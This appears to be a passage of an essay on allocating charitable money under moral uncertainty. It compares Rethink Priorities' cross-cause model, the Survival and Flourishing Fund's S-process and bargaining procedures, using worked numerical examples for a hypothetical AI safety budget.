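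The fund uses 14 worldviews. At launch it combined nine aggregation methods, and Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* now lists six. Each method divides the whole budget, and the fund averages the results, weighted by its credence in each method. This applies the moral marketplace to methods instead of moral theories. No single method decides the whole allocation, but someone still has to choose the weights. Rethink Priorities recommends giving no method more than 50% of the weight.

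The model allocates an imaginary $200 million in steps of $2 million, and the fund applies the resulting percentages to whatever it receives. The whole first round was smaller than one step. The marketplace would still split such a sum between worldviews, but diminishing returns are little reason to divide so small an amount, as with Mustafa's $1,000.

One reader of the launch announcement was sceptical about giving 46% to ordinary animal welfare work when AI might soon transform the world. Marcus Davis, who runs Rethink Priorities, replied that the model already cut the estimated cost-effectiveness of work outside AI by 40%, to allow for extinction or for AI making that work pointless. He chose the 40% figure after informally asking several people, including some at AI labs, and hoped to replace it with something more rigorous.

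Davis said that raising the cut to 90% wouldn't give AI much more and would probably leave less for catastrophic risks overall, because the cut also applies to work on biological and nuclear threats. Each worldview has its own attitude to risk, which helps explain the result. A worldview that dislikes long shots may still reject AI work even when hen welfare looks less effective, and an equal cut to every other cause doesn't change how that worldview ranks those causes against each other. The current model instead allows a separate adjustment for each fund, which can raise or lower the fund's estimated value.

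The far future has a similarly limited influence. Rethink Priorities confirms that if a worldview gives any meaningful weight to effects more than 500 years away, work on catastrophic risks gets a very large score. But five of the 14 worldviews, which together hold 30% of the credence, give no weight to anything beyond 100 years. Under methods that give each worldview its own share, their shares can still go to other causes, however large the future is. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* reports lower confidence in how the allocation is split within catastrophic risks, because the split depends on very uncertain guesses about how much of the danger comes from each source.

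The model still handles some moral views awkwardly. One reader preferred the philosopher W. D. Ross's theory of several basic duties, such as keeping promises and not harming others, and found no worldview for it. Rethink Priorities concedes that its versions of duty-based theories only approximate what those theories would recommend, because the model must give every fund a single score. The original tool had the same difficulty, because some theories concern whether an act is permissible rather than how much good it does. Someone who holds such a theory might have strong views about a campaign that misleads the public about AI, but the theory would not provide a number for the good the campaign does.

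Another reader worried that many of the researchers had backgrounds in animal welfare or catastrophic risks and few in global health. Rethink Priorities also discloses that it has received grants from the EA Animal Welfare Fund, one of the funds it supports. Davis replied to the reader that no organisation in effective altruism is unbiased on these questions, that the reader had misjudged who did most of the work, and that critics can inspect the published inputs and challenge specific numbers. He added that staff often can't predict how changing an input will affect the final allocation, which makes it harder for them to favour a cause, even unconsciously. This unpredictability also makes it harder for donors to tell which inputs matter.

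## The Survival and Flourishing Fund: dividing money among people

The Survival and Flourishing Fund divides its money among real people, unlike the imaginary delegates in Rethink Priorities' software, and each person decides which projects deserve a share. It has organised about $152 million in gifts and grants since 2019, including $35 million in 2025. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was the largest of several funders in earlier rounds and the only one in 2025.

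### How ratings become grants

The fund uses a method called the S-process, short for "simulation process", which Tallinn developed with Andrew Critch and Oliver Habryka. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the funders agree on a panel of "recommenders", who read the applications and work with the funders over a series of meetings. Tallinn now chooses the recommenders for the main round, and many change from year to year. In 2025 there were twelve, divided into three panels called tracks.

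Recommenders normally consider only applicants that have already received a speculation grant, which is a quick payment approved by someone Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers trusts. Each recommender draws a curve for each applicant, showing how much good she thinks the next dollar would do at each level of funding. The curve cannot rise as funding increases. The recommenders then discuss and revise their curves.

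Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he values letting each of them direct another dollar. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has served as a recommender several times, explains the next step in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (Zvi, 2024). The recommenders take turns giving $1,000 to whichever applicant is now highest on their own curves, after accounting for what the others have already given.

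Tallinn makes the final decisions, and can adjust the amounts or make grants that the process didn't recommend. Habryka explained in a 2026 conversation with Austin Chen, who runs a software incubator, that a funder can see which grants another $1 million would fund before deciding whether to spend it. Because the curves extend beyond Tallinn's budget, the fund can tell other donors where further money should go, as it did in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025).

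### Two recommenders and three applicants

Suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, each have $300,000 and give it away $100,000 at a time. The applicants are a safety lab, a campaign for stricter AI laws and a training course. The table shows how much good each recommender thinks a dollar would do as part of an applicant's first, second and third $100,000. Both think any money beyond that would do no good.

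| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Lab | 10, then 8, then 5 | 0 |
| Campaign | 0 | 10, then 7, then 3 |
| Course | 6, then 4, then 2 | 6, then 4, then 2 |

Ana spends her first two turns on the lab, and Ben spends his first two on the campaign. Ana then switches to the course, because she values its first $100,000 at 6 and a third payment to the lab at only 5. Ben also switches to the course, because he values its next $100,000 at 4 and a third payment to the campaign at only 3. Each applicant ends up with $200,000.

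If the funder trusted Ana more and gave her $500,000 and Ben $100,000, the lab would get $300,000, the course $200,000 and the campaign $100,000. Multiplying all of Ben's numbers by a thousand would not change these grants, because he only compares the numbers with each other. As in the moral marketplace, a recommender who claims that her favourite projects matter enormously can get a bigger budget only if she convinces the funder.

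### One champion is enough

With only $200,000 each, Ana would give everything to the lab and Ben would give everything to the campaign. The course would get nothing, even though it is the only applicant they both value and the only one that could get money under a strict unanimity screen.

Ana and Ben both do better without the screen. Counting in units of $100,000, they both estimate that fully funding the course does 6 + 4 + 2 = 12 units of good. Without the screen, the lab does 18 units by Ana's estimate and the campaign does 17 by Ben's.

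But suppose Ben thinks the lab is harmful and values each dollar it gets at −10. His total is then 17 − 20 = −3, and he would prefer the screen. In the S-process he can try to change Ana's mind or publicly disown the grant, but only the funder can block it.

According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the system intentionally favours projects that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund" over those that excite everyone, though only as a general rule. Recommenders publicly disowned two of that year's recommendations, but both stayed on the list.

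The published amounts fit this description. About a third of the organisations on the list got all their money from a single track. Only nine got money from all three, and they received $4.3 million of the $34.3 million recommended. If every grant had needed money from all three tracks, the other seven-eighths would have gone elsewhere or stayed unspent. The tracks disagreed less than these figures suggest, because a recommender who likes a project may run out of money before reaching it, or find that others have already funded it.

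The fund also gives consensus a small role through a simulated participant called the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which spends money according to the average of everyone's curves, weighted so that each person has equal influence. In the example, a simple average would put the course first, with 6 points, ahead of the lab and the campaign, with 5 each. The Mean Recommender accounted for $3.58 million in 2025, about a tenth of the total. It supplied $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR AI, a research organisation that would have received only about $243,000 from the three tracks alone.

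### Freedom, fairness and animals

Two of the three tracks emphasise particular values. The Freedom Track focuses on ways to avoid concentrations of authority and to use AI to strengthen human freedom. The Fairness Track focuses on ways to use AI to empower the disempowered. The University of Southern California (USC) passes on aims to its researchers that include free speech, privacy and private property, as well as wider access to AI and a more diverse group of people governing it.

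| | Recommenders | Planned for 2025 | Recommended in 2025 | Planned for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | $6–12M | $15.0M | $10–20M |
| Freedom Track | 3 | $2–4M | $14.0M | $2–4M |
| Fairness Track | 3 | $2–4M | $1.8M | $2–4M |
| Mean Recommender | Simulated | No figure | $3.6M | No figure |
| Three theme rounds | Separate panels | None | None | $2–4M each |

In *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, JuanGarcia (2025) sorted the 89 recommended organisations by cause, based on their websites. About $29 million (86%) went to AI and about $2.5 million to biosecurity.

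The planned budgets did not predict well how much money each track would direct. The Freedom Track recommended about $4.7 million per person, compared with $2.5 million on the Main Track and $0.6 million on the Fairness Track. Tallinn may have found the Freedom recommenders' reasoning more convincing, or their favourite projects more promising, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that he cares eight times as much about freedom as about fairness.

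The money also didn't go mainly to projects about freedom. The Survival and Flourishing Fund warns that recommenders crossed the boundaries between tracks so often that the tracks became less meaningful. The Freedom Track's largest recommendation was about $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), best known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone. Across all tracks, applications aimed only at freedom got $1.1 million, and those aimed at both freedom and fairness got $10.7 million.

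For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20–40 million. It added separate theme rounds for climate change, animal welfare and "human self-enhancement", which includes technology to make people more intelligent. Each theme round has its own budget and its own recommenders with relevant expertise. The fund planned to announce the main round's results in September and the theme rounds' results by the end of November.

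The theme rounds resemble Open Philanthropy's buckets much more than the tracks do. In a theme round, a climate or animal project competes only with other projects on the same theme. Recommenders on all three tracks consider the same applications, so a Freedom recommender can spend her whole budget on technical safety research.

### Do the recommenders disagree about values?

Zvi describes the job as judging projects by Tallinn's charitable goals. If all the recommenders did that perfectly, they would share the same values and disagree only about how to achieve them.

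Someone with very different moral views could have agreed with most of Zvi's choices in 2024. He gave low priority to training programmes, partly because he thought the field was short of money and time, and partly because he expected other recommenders to favour them. He wanted to spend faster than in 2021 because he thought powerful AI might arrive soon. He admired METR, which evaluates AI systems, but preferred to save most of his budget for projects that would struggle to find other donors.

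The instruction to emphasise freedom also left him with factual questions, such as whether light regulation now would prevent harsher regulation later. He wondered whether promoting freedom meant helping America beat China in AI. When he asked how much weight to give freedom, he was told to give it some, but not to the exclusion of everything else. Few applications made a strong case on those grounds. He ranked those few higher and otherwise funded what seemed best.

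The Fairness Track's choices differ more. In 2025 it recommended nothing for MIRI, the AI Futures Project or Lightcone Infrastructure, which together got about $5 million from the other tracks and the Mean Recommender. It supported the AI & Democracy Foundation and a Cornell University lab that studies responsible AI, which got nothing from the others. The Fairness recommenders may care more about inequality or think extinction is less likely. The curves don't show which, because each rating combines how likely a project is to succeed with how much its success would matter.

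A funder with one set of goals can use the S-process to protect itself against bad judgment. A funder that is also unsure about its goals needs recommenders who will act on different moral views. The theme rounds partly meet this need, but the funder still chooses the themes.

### What people can do that theories can't

Human recommenders know things that an imaginary delegate for a moral theory does not. They can call an applicant or recognise good mathematics, but they have little time. Zvi's panel received well over 100 applications in 2024, and he read most of them only once, although about $1 million depended on his decisions. He was most confident in a project when he could verify excellent work himself, or when someone he trusted was involved or vouched for it. He admits that this gives insiders an advantage.

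The Mean Recommender adds to the workload because it requires every recommender's opinion of every applicant. Habryka told Chen that recommenders should be able to specialise and ignore applications they don't know how to judge. Specialising seems sensible for technical work, though it would make the panel's average harder to interpret.

Tallinn's curve for a recommender combines her values, her knowledge and the quality of her reasoning, and nobody assigns her a credence. This is practical, but it loses the protection credences give against counting the same view twice. Two recommenders who think alike may get twice as much money as one, unless the funder notices and gives each less.

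People can also bluff. If Ana pretends the course is worthless in the example with $300,000 each, she spends her third turn on the lab, and Ben pays for the course's first $100,000 himself. By her real values, the total good rises from 28 to 29 units. Habryka worries about this kind of gaming, which is one reason he wants the funder to move last, after checking how the recommenders reasoned. Zvi's lower ratings for training programmes were partly an open version of this tactic. A project may get nothing if every recommender expects the others to fund it.

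Applicants also adapt to the process. After the 2021 round, Zvi wrote that it rewarded asking for a lot of money and telling a story that linked the applicant to credible people. By 2024 many applicants were doing that. The curves had become more flexible by then, so he could put a high value on an organisation's first $100,000 and almost none on the rest of its request.

Recommenders sometimes have conflicts of interest. Two of the six on the Main Track in 2025, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, lead MIRI. Recommenders declare such conflicts, and their fellow recommenders can vote to exclude them from a decision. The Main Track recommended only $46,000 of MIRI's $1.6 million.

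The fund's managers have power outside the algorithm. Habryka told Chen that in 2026 they blocked speculation grants to all advocacy organisations, including about 25 that had expected the money. He guessed that this delayed between $3 million and $10 million. If his account is right, the managers used a veto that no recommender has, at least over early payments. Habryka is not a neutral critic, since he plans a competing process and runs Lightcone, which was recommended $1.3 million in 2025. His process would run every three months and let several funders watch the simulation before committing money.

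### Letting many donors vote

The fund gives outside donors some influence through matching pledges, which made up $9.7 million of its 2025 recommendations. For example, it would match dollar for dollar up to $1.39 million that MIRI raised elsewhere, so a recommender's support alone would not secure that money.

Quadratic funding goes much further in rewarding broad support. Under the standard formula, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If 100 people give $1 each, the project gets 100² = $10,000, with a sponsor paying the other $9,900. If one person gives $100, the project gets $100. So a project with many mild supporters can easily receive more than one with a single enthusiast, which is the opposite of what usually happens in the S-process.

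Manifund, a platform for charitable funding, ran a community round with a quadratic match. *Evaluations from Manifund's EA Community Choice initiative* describes participants who spread their combined $600 across many projects, partly because of the match but mainly because an extra signal of support seemed more useful to a project than another $10. Donations in such a round can show which projects a community likes, but someone with $300 to give has little reason to investigate 100 applications.

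### Two funders or one twice the size

The S-process has many recommenders, but in 2025 they all depended on Tallinn for funding. Having several tracks wouldn't protect the process if he lost his money or his interest in AI. The AI safety field has a similar weakness because it relies heavily on Coefficient Giving, which spent about twelve times as much on AI in 2025 as Tallinn's fund recommended.

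Under a 2026 proposal, new donors would create a second Coefficient Giving instead of doubling the first. Organisations that depend on one funder ask what it will think before they settle their own strategy. If one of its grantmakers makes a mistake, nobody else may be able to replace the money. A scandal can also cut off a whole field's funding at once, as the collapse of the FTX Foundation in 2022 partly did. Two separate organisations would be less likely to share blind spots than two teams in one office.

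Some evidence suggests that one large funder leaves good projects unfunded. Coefficient Giving says it can typically offer outside donors opportunities 2–5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. A second funder could support research on digital minds, for example, which Good Ventures decided not to fund. The field would still be diversified if each funder followed its own favourite moral theory.

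But a new organisation would start with less experience and might hire its staff from Coefficient Giving. If both recruited from the same small community, they could still make the same mistakes. They would also have to coordinate to avoid paying for the same project twice. Two funders with opposed moral views could waste money by cancelling out each other's work, as in Procreation.

More funders also make it more likely that somebody will pay for a harmful project, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. If each funder has an independent 10% chance of mistaking a dangerous project for a good one, the chance that the project gets money is 10% with one funder, 19% with two, and 79% with fifteen. Good projects also become more likely to get money. If each funder has an independent 50% chance of overlooking a good project, adding a second funder cuts the chance that it is missed from 50%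 to 25%.

Supporters of the proposal answer that they want a handful of large funders rather than hundreds, and that these funders could warn each other about dangerous grants. A lone funder has no peer to talk it out of a mistake. This is a good reason to prefer two funders for most research and training, where a bad grant usually just wastes money. It is a weaker reason for projects that could do irreversible harm, because one funder could ignore the other's warning. Even then, the two could agree that either may veto a narrow class of dangerous projects, and decide everything else separately.

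## One $100 million AI safety budget under each procedure

Suppose a foundation has $100 million for AI safety and is unsure which of two moral views is right. It has 60% credence in a long-term view, on which every future life counts and adding happy lives makes the world better, and 40% in a suffering-focused view. It can fund any mix of three projects. The table gives invented figures for how much good each project would do with the whole budget.

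| Project that gets the whole $100 million | Long-term view | Suffering-focused view |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing extinction | 10 | −5 |
| A campaign against creating digital minds | −5 | 10 |
| Safeguards against AI-enabled cruelty and conflict | 4 | 3 |

Preventing extinction scores badly on the suffering-focused view because a surviving civilisation might create vast suffering. The campaign scores badly on the long-term view because happy digital minds might make up much of a good future. The safeguards score well on both views, though they aren't the top option on either.

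This example assumes that the good done is proportional to the money spent and that unspent money does no good. Diminishing returns would make the procedures' results more similar. For example, under the square-root rule in Rethink Priorities' software, even a foundation certain of the long-term view would give the safeguards about 14% of the budget.

### Budgets without a bargain

Under a unanimity screen, preventing extinction fails on the suffering-focused view and the campaign fails on the long-term view, so the safeguards get all the money. This budget scores 4 on the long-term view and 3 on the suffering-focused view, written (4, 3). The strict and weak screens give the same result because no project scores exactly zero.

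A foundation that follows its favourite theory spends everything on preventing extinction and scores (10, −5). So does one that maximises expected choiceworthiness, if it treats a point on one view as equal to a point on the other:

- Preventing extinction: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4
- Safeguards: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.6
- Campaign: 0.6 × (−5) + 0.4 × 10 = 1

The safeguards come a close second, and would win if the foundation's credence in the long-term view were between about 44% and 57%. Newberry and Ord use a diagram to explain why that range is so limited. If each project is plotted as a point, with one view's score on each axis, averaging can favour a compromise only if its point lies beyond the straight line between the two extremes, and even then only for a narrow range of credences. Here the safeguards lie beyond the line because their two scores add up to 7, while those of any mix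 of extinction work and the campaign add up to 5.

If the foundation splits its money by credence, $60 million goes to preventing extinction and $40 million to the campaign. On the long-term view, the extinction work adds 6 points and the campaign subtracts 2, for a total of 4. On the suffering-focused view, the campaign adds 4 and the extinction work subtracts 3, for a total of 1. The split is therefore no better than the screen on the long-term view and 2 points worse on the suffering-focused one. Two recommenders at the Survival and Flourishing Fund who held these views and had $60 million and $40 million to direct would produce the same allocation, unless one of them changed her mind.

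The safeguards aren't the best use of money on any view, so neither the proportional split nor the favourite-theory rule can ever fund them. Similarly, in the flooded mine that Kaczmarek and colleagues describe, blocking neither shaft wasn't any theory's first choice, but both representatives accepted it as a compromise.

### Budgets that both views would accept

People with opposed moral views can avoid this waste by trading. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) imagines that Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity, while Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity. Both would rather see Oxfam get the $2,000 than have their donations cancel out. If Christopher plans to give $10,000, they can still each move $1,000 to Oxfam, and he gives his other $9,000 to gun control.

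Representatives of the foundation's two views could make the same kind of swap. If each moves $40 million to the safeguards, the long-term representative has $20 million left for preventing extinction. That budget scores (5.2, 1.4), which is higher on both views than the split without bargaining.

But equal swaps are only one possible deal. If *e* is the share of the budget that goes to preventing extinction and the rest goes to the safeguards, the scores are

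- Long-term view: 10*e* + 4 × (1 − *e*) = 4 + 6*e*
- Suffering-focused view: −5*e* + 3 × (1 − *e*) = 3 − 8*e*

Without a deal, the representatives get 4 and 1. The long-term representative gains from a deal if *e* is above zero, and the suffering-focused one gains if it is below 25%. The suffering-focused representative gets the whole benefit of cooperating if *e* is zero, which leaves the long-term one no reason to sign, and the long-term representative gets it all if *e* is 25%.

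In the moral marketplace, the Nash rule maximises the product of the gains, 6*e* × (2 − 8*e*), which is largest when *e* is 12.5%, halfway along the range. The suffering-focused representative puts her $40 million into the safeguards. The long-term representative adds $47.5 million to the safeguards and spends her other $12.5 million on preventing extinction. The budget scores (4.75, 2).

The credence-weighted version of the rule gives similar results if the alternative to a deal is a random dictator. A 60% chance of spending everything on preventing extinction and a 40% chance of spending everything on the campaign has the same average scores as the proportional split, (4, 1). The product becomes (6*e*)^0.6 × (2 − 8*e*)^0.4, which is largest 60% of the way along the range, where preventing extinction gets $15 million.

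If the alternative is to do nothing, both views start from zero and the product is (4 + 6*e*)^0.6 × (3 − 8*e*)^0.4. The product falls if *e* rises above zero or if money moves to the campaign, so the safeguards get everything. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the weighted Nash rule is equivalent to averaging the logarithms of the gains. Equal proportional increases in a gain therefore count equally, so raising it from 1 to 2 counts as much as raising it from 5 to 10. The safeguards already give both views a substantial gain, and more extinction work would reduce the suffering-focused view's gain by too large a fraction.

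| Method | Extinction | Campaign | Safeguards | Long-term score | Suffering-focused score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity screen | 0 | 0 | $100M | 4 | 3 |
| Favourite theory | $100M | 0 | 0 | 10 | −5 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | $100M | 0 | 0 | 10 | −5 |
| Proportional split | $60M | $40M | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Equal swaps | $20M | 0 | $80M | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| Marketplace with the Nash rule | $12.5M | 0 | $87.5M | 4.75 | 2 |
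| Weighted Nash, random dictator | $15M | 0 | $85M | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| Weighted Nash, doing nothing | 0 | 0 | $100M | 4 | 3 |

The moral parliament has no row because its rules don't determine a single budget. Delegates who believe a lottery will decide have reason to accept any budget with up to $25 million for preventing extinction and the rest for the safeguards. If the 60 long-term delegates knew the majority would win, they would spend everything on preventing extinction.

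In this example, bargaining mostly funds the project that passes the screen, but it also funds some extinction-risk work that the screen forbids. The long-term representative prefers bargaining, while the suffering-focused representative would rather keep her veto because she scores 3 under the screen and only 2 under bargaining.

On the common scale, the marketplace budget averages 3.65, slightly more than the screen's 3.6 and about 9% less than the maximum of 4. The split without bargaining averages only 2.8. If the foundation gives each view its own money, most of the benefit comes from letting the representatives bargain with each other.

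### Whether an objection should stop a grant

The screen does well here only because the safeguards are nearly as good as either side's favourite. If they scored only (1, 1), the screen would still give them the whole budget, but the marketplace would return to the 60/40 split, which scores (4, 1). The long-term view would then score 3 points lower under the screen than under the marketplace, and the suffering-focused view would score the same under both.

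The representatives will make a deal only if the safeguards keep more than about 71% of their original value. The threshold is much lower for Ord's donors because gun-rights and gun-control donations cancel out completely. Even if each donor thinks her own campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's, Oxfam only has to be more than a quarter as good per dollar as her own cause. In the foundation's case, a dollar for one side's project undoes only half the good of a dollar for the other side's, so splitting the money wastes less and a compromise has to be better to be worth making.

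If the safeguards score (4, 3) again but preventing extinction is only very slightly bad on the suffering-focused view, at −0.1 instead of −5, the screen still blocks it. A plain 60/40 split would now score (4, 3.94), matching the screen's score on the long-term view and beating it on the suffering-focused view. The veto would therefore make the outcome worse on the view it was supposed to protect.

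If the foundation had only 1% credence in the suffering-focused view, the marketplace would give about $98 million to preventing extinction and $2 million to the safeguards, but the screen would still give everything to the safeguards. If the foundation also had 1% credence in a third view that considers safeguards harmful because they slow down AI and also opposes the other two projects, the screen would leave all $100 million unspent.

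A less drastic test applies to the whole budget rather than to each grant. *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests choosing a mix of projects that is better than doing nothing on every plausible view, even if some of the projects are harmful on one of those views. In its example, a donor can fund programmes for poor people, farmed animals or wild animals. The first two might each harm another group, but a suitable mix of all three leaves every group better off.

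Under that test, the foundation could spend up to $37.5 million on preventing extinction if the rest went to the safeguards. It could also adopt the 60/40 split made without bargaining, since that split's scores, 4 and 1, are both above zero. But the post also recommends rejecting any mix that is worse than another on some view and no better on any view. That rules out the 60/40 split, because spending everything on the safeguards scores 4 and 3.

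A commenter on the post pointed out that hedging is much less appealing if the views share a common scale. If a mix does more good than harm in total, at least one project in it must do so by itself, and the donor could put all her money there. The author accepted this for a risk-neutral donor, but replied that hedging is mainly for cases where the effects can't simply be added up. The author also says that favoring mixes that are good on every view is a personal preference, not a requirement of rationality.

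This is still a better test than a screen on individual grants because it protects each view from a budget that does harm overall, without letting a small objection block a project whose harm another grant can offset. But it allows budgets ranging from $37.5 million for extinction work to about $44 million for the campaign, with the rest going to the safeguards. The foundation needs a bargaining rule or some other method to choose among these budgets.

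Nash bargaining with doing nothing as the fallback also lets one grant's benefits offset another's harms. With the original numbers, it gives the same budget as the screen. With the weak safeguards, it gives about $53 million to preventing extinction and $47 million to the campaign, which scores (3, 2). Both views prefer that to the screen's (1, 1), although each objects to one of the grants.

### Whether stakes should count

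If every score on the suffering-focused view were ten times as large, the three projects would score −50, 100 and 30 on that view. The averages would be −14 for preventing extinction, 37 for the campaign and 14.4 for the safeguards. A foundation that maximises expected choiceworthiness would move all its money from preventing extinction to the campaign. The Nash budgets wouldn't change, because the Nash rule is scale invariant.

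A much smaller change is enough to move the whole budget. Multiplying the suffering-focused scores by about 1.13 to 1.93 makes the safeguards the best choice, and a larger multiplier favours the campaign. The foundation would need to know the exchange rate between the two views to within a factor of two, and it's hard to see how it could find that out.

It could instead rescale the scores so that both views have the same variance across the three projects, as MacAskill and colleagues suggest for theories without a common scale. That cancels the factor of ten, so preventing extinction gets all the money both before and after the change.

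Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give one example that favours acting on a less likely view when its stakes are high, and another that counts against it. In the first, a person is 60% confident that eating meat is fine and 40% confident that it is as bad as cannibalism. She likes vegetarian food nearly as much, so they think she may well have reason to avoid meat. In the second, Heiyau is almost sure that insects feel nothing. But because there are about ten billion billion insects, she devotes almost all her time and money to relieving their possible suffering, which is at least arguably inappropriate.

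The foundation's 40% credence makes its situation much more like the meat-eater's than Heiyau's. If it learned that the suffering at stake was ten times greater than it had thought, it would be strange for the budget to stay the same, so ignoring such a discovery is a serious drawback of Nash bargaining. But if the factor of ten is only a guess about how to match two moral scales, moving $100 million seems worse than leaving the budget unchanged.

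With the original numbers, averaging also gives the kind of result that Kaczmarek and colleagues object to. Spending everything on preventing extinction may be the best gamble when it is uncertain which view is right, but it is a poor compromise because it scores 5 points below doing nothing on the suffering-focused view.

### What happens without a deal

The Nash rule ignores a change in a whole view's scale, but it does respond when one project becomes worse relative to the others on the same view. It can respond in a surprising direction. The table varies only the suffering-focused score for preventing extinction:

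| Suffering-focused score for preventing extinction | Marketplace | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | $60M extinction, $40M campaign | $100M extinction |
| −2.5 | $4.5M extinction, $95.5M safeguards | $100M extinction |
| −5 | $12.5M extinction, $87.5M safeguards | $100M extinction |
| −10 | $19M extinction, $81M safeguards | $100M safeguards |

As the value that the suffering-focused view assigns to extinction prevention falls from −2.5 to −10, the marketplace funds more of that work. Without a deal, the long-term representative would spend her $60 million on preventing extinction, and the worse the suffering-focused representative considers that outcome, the more she will concede to avoid it. Averaging instead moves money from preventing extinction to the safeguards as the value falls, as most people would expect.

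At an extinction score of −1, the two sides don't make a deal, because the 60/40 split now scores 3.4 on the suffering-focused view and the safeguards would score only 3. The budget changes suddenly when the extinction score rises past about −1.7, as the marketplace switches from giving almost everything to the safeguards to giving $60 million to preventing extinction. Both budgets score about (4, 3) there, so the change hardly matters to the representatives, but it would matter a great deal to the organisations that applied for grants.

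These results depend on the assumption that each representative may spend her share however she likes if talks fail. Other assumptions change the extinction budget as follows, using the original scores and the credence-weighted Nash rule:

| If the representatives don't agree | Starting scores | Money for preventing extinction |
|---|---|---|
| The foundation spends nothing | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Each view gets its lowest score | −5 and −5 | 0 |
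| A lottery picks one view | 4 and 1 | $15M |
| The majority decides | 10 and −5 | $100M |

If the majority decides, bargaining achieves nothing, because the long-term representative can already get her ideal budget and has no reason to accept another. Negotiations between foundation trustees who vote by simple majority are therefore unlikely to resemble the marketplace, even if their moral views divide 60/40.

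If bargaining starts from the lowest scores (the anti-utopia point), the safeguards only just get the whole budget, because any credence above 60% in the long-term view would move some money to preventing extinction. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a simpler case with the same structure. One option scores 1 under the first theory and 0 under the second, another does the reverse, and a compromise scores 0.7 under both. From the same starting point, Nash bargaining selects the compromise whenever the credence in each theory is between 30% and 70%. The safeguards are a weaker compromise, so they get the whole budget only when the foundation's credence in the long-term view is between about 47% and 60%.

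A starting point of spending nothing favors a view focused mainly on avoiding harm, while a starting point of dividing the money favors a view with a large credence and an ambitious project. The foundation should therefore choose its rule before it sees the applications. Otherwise, trustees who want more work on extinction risk could choose the starting point that produces it and present the result as a compromise.

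### A position the foundation can't divide

Now suppose the foundation must also decide whether to publicly back a pause in AI development. Unlike its budget, 60% of which can go to one project, its public support can't be divided. Suppose that support is worth 1 point on the long-term view and −4 on the suffering-focused view, on which a pause mainly makes survival more likely. Staying silent scores zero on both.

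| Method | Public position |
|---|---|
| Unanimity screen | Stay silent |
| Favourite theory | Back the pause |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Stay silent, since 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 4 = −1 |
| Marketplace with a lottery | 60% chance of backing the pause |
| Marketplace, most likely result | Back the pause |
| Nash bargaining from doing nothing | Stay silent |

The moral parliament would also back the pause if this were the only question, since 60 delegates favour it and there is no compromise available. Averaging agreed with the favourite-theory rule on the budget, where both favoured preventing extinction, but it agrees with the screen on the pause because the objection is four times as strong as the support.

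Kaczmarek and colleagues would have the foundation consider both questions together, since its board can decide them at the same meeting. Without a deal, the representatives would split the budget 60/40 and hold a lottery over the pause, for expected scores of 4.6 and −1.4. Under the Nash rule, they agree that the foundation will stay silent and spend $32.5 million on preventing extinction and $67.5 million on the safeguards, which raises the scores to 5.95 and 0.4.

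Both sides do better than if they had settled the questions separately. The separate budget deal scores (4.75, 2). Adding the lottery over the pause brings the expected scores to (5.35, −0.4), while backing the pause outright brings them to (5.75, −2). The long-term representative gives up a public statement that matters little to her in exchange for another $20 million for a project she values much more.

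The suffering-focused representative has less reason to be pleased. The foundation stays silent, as it would have if nobody had mentioned the pause, but preventing extinction gets $20 million more. In effect, she has paid the long-term representative not to have the foundation make a statement. The long-term representative could keep collecting such payments if she kept finding cheap public positions that the suffering-focused representative strongly opposed.

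A foundation could reasonably avoid this by making public statements in its own name only when both views approve, while still bargaining over its money. The unanimity screen would then apply only to statements. Grants to groups that campaign for or against a pause would stay in the budget, where the foundation can divide them.

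## AI safety grants that some moral views oppose

A screen across moral views should count only moral objections to AI safety grants, though people oppose these grants for other reasons too. Mowshowitz's *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* highlights some charities for donors who share the charity's goals and model of the world. A critic may reject either one. To tell which, a funder can ask whether the critic would still object if he accepted the funder's view of the facts. Someone who calls safety research a waste because he thinks AI isn't dangerous would drop that objection if he came to believe in the danger, but someone who thinks human extinction would be no loss would still object.

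Funders rarely publish answers to moral objections, so except where a funder has stated its reasons, the claims below about how each procedure would treat a grant are inferences.

### Technical research against extinction

In September 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended $28.7 million over three years to FAR.AI, according to a copy of the grant record in Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*. The grant funds a larger technical team, an internship and fellowship programme, and a governance team. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) also names Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the year's main supporters, but on these figures most of the money came from Open Philanthropy.

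People with suffering-focused views object that work which only helps humanity survive also makes s-risks more likely. This is a moral objection, since they can agree that the research prevents extinction and still oppose it. The philosopher David Benatar goes further in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), arguing that coming into existence is always a harm and that it would be better if humanity died out. But he distinguishes extinction through people having no more children from extinction through killing, which further harms the victims. An AI that killed everyone would cause that further harm, so even his view doesn't clearly count against preventing it.

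Whether the suffering-focused objection applies to FAR.AI depends on the effects of its research. FAR.AI aims to make advanced AI more trustworthy and beneficial, which could improve the future as well as raise the chance of survival. In the earlier example, a better chance of survival raised the overall chance of an s-risk from 4% to 4.5%. But if the same research also cut the proportion of surviving futures that contain an s-risk from 5% to 4.4%, the overall chance would stay at about 4%. A larger cut would lower the overall chance, which would give a suffering-focused funder a reason to fund the research herself.

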